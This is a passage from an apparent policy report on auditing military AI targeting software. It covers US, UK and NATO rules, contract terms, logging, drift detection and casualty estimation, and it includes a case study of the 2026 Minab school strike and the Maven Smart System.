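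The directive is also a poor fit for targeting software. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definition to rewriting it completely. Until the definition changes, a ranking tool can influence thousands of strikes without going through the approval process for an autonomous weapon.

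The 2026 strategy documents put speed first. In a memo of January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that Hegseth also told the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On June 5 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. According to Gallego (2026), the existing directive includes geographic limits and a way to terminate an attack. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the department would reduce the risks if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December.

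NSPM-11 also bars AI that embeds "ideological bias", according to a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. The phrase appears to refer to political slant, so it gives an auditor little basis for demanding separate error rates for herders and townspeople.

Testing capacity has meanwhile shrunk. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation runs an office that checks weapons independently of the services that buy them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered a cut of about half the office's staff, and Liang reports that the department's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A draft defense act that a Senate committee approved in June 2026 would require the office to ensure that autonomous weapons work in realistic conditions, which it could hardly do well with a third of its funding.

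The defense act for fiscal year 2026, already law, requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09 for a weapon and to give its reasons in unclassified form. The department must also develop a standard framework for assessing AI models by June 2027 and assess its major systems by January 2028. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so the Maven Smart System almost certainly qualifies, but a classifier that only a few drone crews use might not. Basumallik and colleagues note that the framework has to cover compliance with ethical principles, which could include the principle that AI be "equitable", but that Congress set no performance thresholds.

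The Senate draft for fiscal year 2027 goes further, requiring records of the data and logic behind target selection. The House draft mostly instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy. Neither had become law by July 2026, and the final text may differ from both. The department is already preparing a new organization for these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on guidance issued two months after Hegseth proposed the command. If the department fields systems before the assessment framework exists, it will do so without that common standard.

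### Britain, NATO and Ireland

Britain has more detailed guidance on ethics than on law. Its defense ministry has five principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. An internal directive, JSP 936, explains how to apply them. It requires project teams, for example, to identify everyone who interacts with a system and work out how much each person needs to understand. The result is close to the list of users and explanations an auditor needs.

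Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics in one section of JSP 936 and only three on law. The passages on assurance (checking that a system meets its requirements) do not mention the law. When they wrote, the ministry had not published the legal section of its handbook for AI practitioners. A British auditor will therefore find a clear instruction to look for bias but little help deciding when a gap makes a system unlawful to use.

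Companies increasingly develop military AI with private money and offer the finished product for sale, and the law of armed conflict does not oblige them to design it for lawful use. The ministry may then discover a problem so late that it has to choose between a costly redesign, limits that make the system much less useful, and the risk of breaking the law. Sari and Evans want the ministry to turn its legal duties into specific requirements and explain them to companies early. Before anyone trains the model, for example, the ministry could publish the groups and conditions on which a product has to be tested for bias.

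NATO's 2021 principles include lawfulness, explainability and traceability, and bias mitigation. Members have made a political commitment to them, but the principles set no error limits, and each state has to put them into practice. Ireland wants firmer rules. In the UN talks, it called for a future framework to include "positive obligations and commitments" on bias in autonomous weapons, as quoted by SIPRI, but this proposal does not yet require anyone to run a test.

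| Document | Legal force | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law of armed conflict | Binding law | In force, with no explicit rule on bias in AI |
| US defense act for 2026 | Binding on the Pentagon | Waiver notices required now, assessments of major systems by January 2028 |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding on department staff, with waivers | 2023 version public, update overdue |
| US principles of 2020 | Aims, partly built into the directive | No error limits |
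| US defense drafts for 2027 | None until enacted | House and Senate versions differed in July |
| UK JSP 936 | Internal directive | Detailed on ethics, thin on law |
| NATO principles | Political commitment | Left to members to apply |

### Who can carry out the audit

Internal testers can see classified footage, talk to the crews, and start before the design is final. But they work for an organization that wants the system. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) find in *Can AI be Auditable?* that outsiders rarely regard internal audits of civilian AI as credible, partly because organizations seldom share the results. External auditors are more independent, but if they start after deployment, they may discover harm that has already happened.

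In the European Union, independent organizations called notified bodies check some high-risk civilian AI systems before sale. The EU's AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so a military force has to create its own equivalent. It could use a test office that reports to the legislature, a government laboratory, or outside experts with security clearance. The program office should not control the auditor's budget or next job, and the auditor needs the right to send an unedited report to whoever decides whether to field the system.

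Secrecy makes this harder. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the Directive 3000.09 review of any particular weapon. Some of this secrecy is justified, because if the enemy learns that the software overlooks people in brown cloaks, its fighters will wear them. But a force could publish which groups it tested, how many people were in each, who carried out the audit and whether the system passed, without revealing the software's weaknesses. It could also give the full results to a legislative committee in private. If it does neither, the public has only the force's word that an audit took place.

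Some technical experts told SIPRI that military systems based on machine learning are too opaque to audit sufficiently. Their opacity is a good reason to distrust a neat explanation of their output, but an auditor can still count their errors.

### What to put in the contract

A supplier's general promises are a weak substitute for enforceable rights. Palantir, for instance, accepts a responsibility to ensure that its products are "informed" by its customers' obligations under the law of armed conflict. As Sari and Evans point out, this is not necessarily the same as ensuring compliance. A force has most bargaining power before it signs, so the contract should contain terms like these:

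- The supplier opens its data records and labeling instructions to an independent examiner, and names any general-purpose model on which the product is built.
- The force can test every version on its own footage, which the supplier never sees, so that developers can't tune the model to the test.
- The force owns the logs of inputs, outputs, versions and thresholds, and keeps them when the contract ends.
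- The supplier announces every update, and the unit installs it only after the force has repeated the tests for each group. The previous version stays available.
- If a group's error rate exceeds the agreed limit, the supplier has to correct the fault at its own expense or refund the price.

Of all the terms, retesting takes the force the most time. With an update every three weeks, there are about 17 a year. The force can rerun a stored set of test footage automatically, but the operator trial described earlier takes 40 analysts 30 hours each, or 1,200 hours. It would be sensible to repeat that trial only if an update changes the display or clearly changes the errors. If an urgent security fix can't wait even for the automatic test, the unit could install it with the red boxes turned off until the results arrive.

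US policy helps with some of these terms. According to Carahsoft's summary, NSPM-11 requires the government to guarantee, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can modify or disable a fielded system without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects the force against unannounced updates, but an approved change may still be untested. The 2027 draft would also require contractors to justify restrictions on technical data, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary. At present, a buyer may have to argue for access to such data.

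Other parts of the policy could discourage suppliers from being frank. NSPM-11 orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). A supplier worried about losing its contract might leave out a warning that its model performs badly in snow, even though the warning does not restrict use. The contract should therefore require suppliers to disclose known weaknesses and protect them from penalties for doing so. The force can then use these disclosures to set its own limits on the system.

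### Whether audits legitimize weapons that should be banned

Some opponents of military AI object to making bias reduction the starting point. Ray Acheson, who directs the disarmament program Reaching Critical Will, urged states to question why they are integrating AI into military systems at all, and to work to stop it. Acheson (2025), in *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, also warns that someone could deliberately program a weapon to target people with certain markers of identity. An audit that looked only for accidental bias could certify that such a weapon was working as designed.

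An auditor can partly answer that point by examining every feature in the target profile as well as the error rates. The broader worry is harder to answer. A certificate could make an attack look more careful than it was, and even equal error rates between two groups would not answer the objection that no machine should select a person to kill.

The usual reply is that armed forces already use such software (Maven has more than 100,000 users), and that refusing to audit it would leave civilians exposed to errors nobody has measured. This is persuasive for systems already in service, but weaker for a weapon nobody has fielded, because the audit may help bring it into use. Auditing is also compatible with campaigning for a ban, since a documented failure to recognize surrender would be strong evidence for prohibiting weapons that target people. But this depends on whether an audit can lead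 to rejection. If a force never rejects or restricts anything and publishes no results, Acheson's side has good reason to think its audits are only for show.

Supporters also argue that AI could reduce civilian harm, for example by spotting people whom planners would have missed. Acheson replies that these benefits have so far been asserted without evidence. The supporters' claim is plausible for particular tasks, and a force could test it by comparing planners' counts of civilians with and without the software. But even if software lowers the error rate, the number of wrongful targets can rise if the force selects more targets. For example, analysts working alone who select 1,000 targets with a 2 percent error rate would choose 20 wrongful targets, while a force whose software halves that rate but allows it to select 5,000 would choose 50.

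The case for fielding AI is stronger when the software only looks for civilians and protected buildings and doesn't propose targets. Even then, the force has to check that planners don't treat a failure to detect civilians as proof that none are there.

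## Checking the system in use and investigating a strike

Approval is based on tests of one software version, using footage from a few places and dates. Once a unit starts using the system, the seasons change, people move and the supplier sends updates, so somebody has to keep checking that the test results still hold. If a strike goes wrong, investigators need to reconstruct what the software displayed and how people responded. The unit has to keep records for both tasks from the first day of use, because it can't recreate them later.

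### What to log for each recommendation

For one red box from the drone classifier, the log might look like this:

| What to log | Example | Question it answers later |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and their dates | Video from 17:42 on November 14, village map last verified in March 2023 | Was any of the evidence out of date? |
| Software | Model version 4.2, threshold 0.7 | Had the force tested this version? |
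| Output | "Probable fighter", score 0.83 | How close was the case to the threshold? |
| Explanation shown | Heatmap with the man's shoulder highlighted | What reason did the analyst see? |
| Human action | Analyst watched the clip for 48 seconds, did not open the map and passed the box on | Did anyone check the evidence? |
| Later evidence | A patrol identified the man as a farmer on November 20 | Was the output right? |

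Databases usually record when somebody last edited an entry. A clerk who corrects a spelling mistake or copies the entry into a new system changes that date without checking whether the building it lists as a barracks is still one. The log therefore needs a separate date for when someone last verified the content, and a record of how they did it.

The log also has to store the explanation exactly as the analyst saw it. If investigators generate a new heatmap months later, it may come from a newer model and highlight something else.

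A log of red boxes alone doesn't show which civilians the software missed. To find them, the unit can save one random video frame for every minute of flight, including frames with no detections, and have someone look for people without a box or outline. Ten hours of flying would produce 600 frames, which would take 100 minutes to check at ten seconds each. An office outside the unit should receive a copy of the whole log every day, so that nobody under investigation can alter it.

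### How to detect drift

Drift is a growing mismatch between the data a system was built on and the conditions in which it is used. For example, snow may cover the hills, a curfew may change when people walk home, or the fighters may leave. Rerunning the stored test footage will reveal a change in the software but not in the surroundings, because the footage stays the same. To detect a change in the surroundings, the auditor compares recent outputs with those from the approval tests.

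Suppose the scores of everyone the drone classifier detected in the hills were distributed like this:

| Score | At approval | This month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 28% | 34% |
| 0.7 or higher (red box) | 2% | 6% |

The population stability index, a measure that banks use to monitor credit scores, summarizes the difference:

index = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

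Here it comes to 0.07. By a common rule of thumb, anything below 0.1 is stable, yet the share of people with red boxes has tripled. The auditor should track that share directly in each area, because red boxes put people at risk.

The tripling doesn't show whether the software has become less accurate or more fighters have arrived. The unit can only find out by checking the software against cases where the answer is known. Suppose that each week the drone films 100 herders whom patrols meet later that day and confirm to be civilians. At approval, the software wrongly marked 2 in 100. The unit could set an alarm to go off when six or more are wrongly marked in a week. If the error rate had not changed, this would cause less than one false alarm a year on average. If the rate had risen to 8 in 100, the alarm would have an 82 percent chance of going off in any given week. But patrols only meet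 people in places they can reach, so the unit should list the remaining areas as unmonitored.

None of these checks would catch an outdated record. If a barracks becomes a school and the database still lists a barracks, the software receives the same input as before. The only warning signs are the age of the record and a conflict with another source. An auditor can count how many of the entries used each week have not been verified in more than a year.

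Keeping records up to date takes far fewer analysts in peacetime, when the work can be spread out. Suppose a target database has 10,000 entries and an analyst can verify 40 a day. One analyst could verify them all in 250 working days, but doing it in the week before a war would take 36 analysts.

### Events that should trigger a new audit

A change to the software, the threshold or the area should reopen the legal review, as explained earlier. Other events should trigger at least a partial audit:

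- a drift alarm for any group or area
- a credible report that a strike killed civilians or hit a protected building, even if the unit disputes it
- a rise in daily targets above the number assumed in the operator trial
- the departure of people the approval relied on, such as specialists in civilian harm
- the first large-scale use of a target list drawn up in peacetime
- the expiry of the approval.

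If the number of daily targets rises, the unit may only need to run a new operator trial. After a report of civilian deaths, it must immediately search the log for similar cases. If an old map contributed to the deaths, the unit has to find every pending target that depends on the same map and hold those strikes until someone has checked the targets.

### Why mistakes in war are hard to count

The force can't count the drone classifier's mistakes without knowing who the marked people were, and after a strike it often can't find out. The people are dead, and the enemy may hold the area. The force's own records may also list dead civilians as fighters, as in the earlier example of the farmers.

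Missing reports can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose mistaken strikes kill 40 people in a town and 40 herders in hills that have no phone network. Hospitals, neighbors and reporters document 30 of the deaths in the town but only 8 in the hills. Mistaken strikes then appear to have killed almost four times as many townspeople as herders.

Outside organizations can fill some of the gaps. To identify victims at the school in Minab, Airwars (2026) searched dozens of sources for names and rebuilt family trees to link siblings and parents. When a government official reports a death, Airwars adds it to its minimum count only after finding an independent source. Iranian officials had reported 168 deaths, but a local prosecutor reduced the toll to 156 in April. Airwars initially confirmed 152 deaths. By October it had identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or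 younger.

With two lists of victims, a statistician can also estimate how many deaths are on neither:

estimated deaths = (names on list A × names on list B) / names on both

Suppose a hospital lists 40 dead, a monitoring group lists 60, and 24 names are on both lists. Multiplying 40 by 60 and dividing by 24 gives an estimate of 100 deaths. The lists contain 76 different names, so about 24 deaths are on neither list. The method assumes that people on one list are no more likely than the rest of the dead to be on the other. If both lists depend on phone reports, both will miss herders without phones, and the estimate will be too low.

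Casualty records can't show why somebody died, so an auditor has to match the time and place of each death with the force's log to see whether the software marked the person, failed to detect them or played no part.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The site had once been part of a neighboring Revolutionary Guard base, according to an Associated Press assessment published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The school had its own fence but was still within the base's outer walls. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* shows that anyone could have found the school online.

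When news of the war arrived, teachers began calling parents to collect their children. Many of the bereaved parents told reporters they had half an hour or less to do so. Witness accounts collected by Airwars place the first missile strike between 11:16 and 11:20 and the second less than a minute later. UN investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the base, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026).

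Within days, NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) suggested that the missiles had hit the school as part of a precision strike on the base, possibly because of outdated targeting information. On March 11, the New York Times reported a preliminary finding from the US military's investigation. According to the summary in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), officers at US Central Command had created the target coordinates with outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

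Three sources told CNN that senior officers had bypassed repeated warnings that old intelligence needed to be verified again, and that this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

An outdated record can cause such a mistake without any AI. In 1999, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the US government blamed maps and databases that did not show the embassy's new location.

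### What the UN mission found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported on September 17 that it had found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had attacked the school and committed a war crime. This standard is lower than the one for proof in a criminal trial. According to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. It ruled out a stray missile and collateral damage from an attack on the base.

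This doesn't mean that the planners knew the building was a school, because they would have aimed at it just as precisely if they had believed an old record. The most important finding for an audit is that the United States failed to do everything feasible to verify that it was attacking a military objective, as quoted by Lotz (2026) in *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*.

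The mission asked US officials for information and a meeting but received no response, so it worked without the military's records. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, though Admiral Cooper told Congress in May that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, and President Trump said in June that "nobody did that on purpose".

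### What Bloomberg reported about Maven

Most public information about the Maven Smart System's role appears to come from Bloomberg, which spoke to people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes Bloomberg's reporting. Military records still labeled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. The software had also cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

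According to the same account, specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions that affected the team's role. It did not report that Maven ordered or carried out the attack. Retired general David Petraeus has said he believes a person made the final decision.

Many other outlets have repeated these claims, but they all rely on Bloomberg's unnamed sources. The claim that the record was outdated has broader support, because the New York Times and CNN reported it separately and it is consistent with the site's history.

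| Claim | Basis | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A US missile hit the school | UN mission, weapons experts and early US assessments reported by CNN | Strong |
| The military used an outdated record of the site | Bloomberg, CNN and the New York Times, all citing unnamed sources | Strong, but without published documents |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's sources | Plausible, not officially confirmed |
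| Staff trusted Maven too much | Bloomberg's sources | Plausible, with no published measurements |
| Civilian harm specialists did not assess the site | Bloomberg's sources | Plausible, not officially confirmed |
| A model was biased against a group of people | None | No evidence |

The known fault was stale data. Nobody has shown that demographic bias in a model played any part in the strike.

It is not publicly known whether the screen showed the record's age, what reason Maven gave for its recommendation, how long anyone examined it or who approved the target. An auditor could learn all of this from a complete log. It would be harder to establish whether the military would have attacked the school without Maven, since people compiling a target list by hand could have included the school because of the same record. Bloomberg's account suggests that the software left people with less time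 and less inclination to check the record.

### Why the US investigation stalled

The first two stages of the military's damage assessment were completed within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that by early July nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the satellite images and other intelligence about a strike. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced it and that the two could not run at the same time, but one of CNN's sources disagreed.

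The independent investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official attributed the delay since then to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. CNN's sources also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so only a handful of officers could read them. Other commanders, who were still ordering strikes on Iran, could not use them to avoid similar mistakes.

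A force can reduce this problem by investigating causes separately from blame, as aviation does. Within days, investigators could have warned every unit not to strike targets whose records were old, without naming anyone or deciding who was at fault. Sending their findings to someone outside the command that carried out the strike would also help.

In October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the findings until after the midterm elections, according to EconoTimes. Senator Gillibrand called for the report's release after the reported delay (*Gillibrand urges release of Iran school strike report after reported delay*, on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com). The elections took place on November 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have released its report by early December.

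### Which stage of an audit would have caught the error

Checks during use had the best chance of catching the error, because the school was safe until somebody put it on the list for that day. A rule to remove any target whose current use had not been verified within the past year would have sent the entry back to an analyst, who could then have compared it with recent images and searched for the school online.

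The auditor could have found the general problem earlier, at the data stage, but only if the audit covered the target database as well as the training images. If 2 percent of the entries were out of date, a random sample of 150 would have had a 95 percent chance of containing at least one of them. The sample would probably not have included the school, but a single outdated entry should have led the force to recheck every target planned for the first day.

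A trial of operators could have revealed whether staff trusted Maven too much. The clips in the trial described earlier contained only the model's mistakes. For a system like Maven, the auditor should also insert real buildings with outdated labels and count how many the staff approve. At the approval stage, the official could have made the use of Maven conditional on a review by civilian harm specialists, so that their departure would have suspended the approval.

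Comparing the model's error rates between groups would almost certainly not have helped, because even a perfectly fair and accurate model would have passed on the wrong label if it took the label from the database.

A heatmap would have been just as useless. If a model had classified a satellite image of the site, the heatmap might have highlighted a walled compound next to a naval base, which would have looked like a good reason to attack. If the recommendation came straight from the database, there was no image classification to explain. A provenance record would have shown who supplied the label and how old it was, and an analyst could have seen that the label conflicted with newer images and the school's own website.

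Even then, someone would have had to act on the information, and officers reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Software that withholds outdated entries until a person confirms them is therefore safer than software that displays a date, which a hurried analyst may ignore.

The confirmation also has to use the right evidence. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the school was one of more than 30 with the same name for children from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. The children were civilians whatever their parents did. But if analysts had looked only at phones or movements, they might have found Guard members at the gate every morning and concluded that the old label was correct.

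### What has changed since the strike

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg, reports that the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

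These changes address the known fault, but Maven can't correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If nobody fixes the entry there, the wrong label may reappear in the next target list. Pentagon officials also say that Maven doesn't select or remove targets on its own, so a warning from the software protects civilians only if a person reads it and removes the target. According to The Yeshiva World, some defense officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly errors.

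The new checks could also introduce a bias that the old system didn't have. The school in Minab had a website, so a search of public information could have found it. A village school without a website might not trigger a warning, and analysts could take the absence of a warning as confirmation that the building is military. Poor and remote communities would then have less protection than others.

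An auditor can test for this by taking 200 real schools, half with websites and half without, and giving each a false military label in a copy of the database. If the software flags 92 of the 100 schools with websites and 55 of the 100 without, the force should not treat the absence of a flag as evidence that a label is correct. It would need recent images or local knowledge for any building with little or no online presence.

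### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

A single strike can't show whether AI makes targeting more or less dangerous overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for Airwars, looks at the US campaign in Somalia, where the Maven software was introduced in December 2017. US forces had already carried out raids and drone strikes there for more than a decade, which allows a comparison of the periods before and after. Shabibi reports that civilian harm increased afterward and finds no evidence that the software reduced it.

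The increase alone is weak evidence that Maven caused harm, because other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command announced 35 strikes there in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If the average harm per strike had stayed the same, the extra strikes would have raised total harm by 80 percent. Recorded harm can also rise because monitoring groups pay more attention to a conflict.

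It is also unclear how much the software influenced the strikes. Shabibi notes that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria that used Maven's algorithms is still classified, and outside analysts face the same difficulty in Somalia. The first models' marks flickered so much that drone analysts soon stopped using them, even though the models were trained on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage and should have suited local conditions. While analysts were ignoring the software, it could not have caused or prevented many deaths. Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, called Somalia "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known US wars, so results from there may not apply elsewhere.

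The finding that no evidence shows a reduction in harm is more useful, because it bears directly on the claim that AI makes strikes more precise. Anyone who makes that claim should be able to support it with data. The Pentagon could compare civilian deaths per strike between strikes that used Maven and strikes in the same months that did not. It would have to match the strikes by type of target and surroundings, since units may use the software mainly in difficult cases, and check its own files against outside casualty records.
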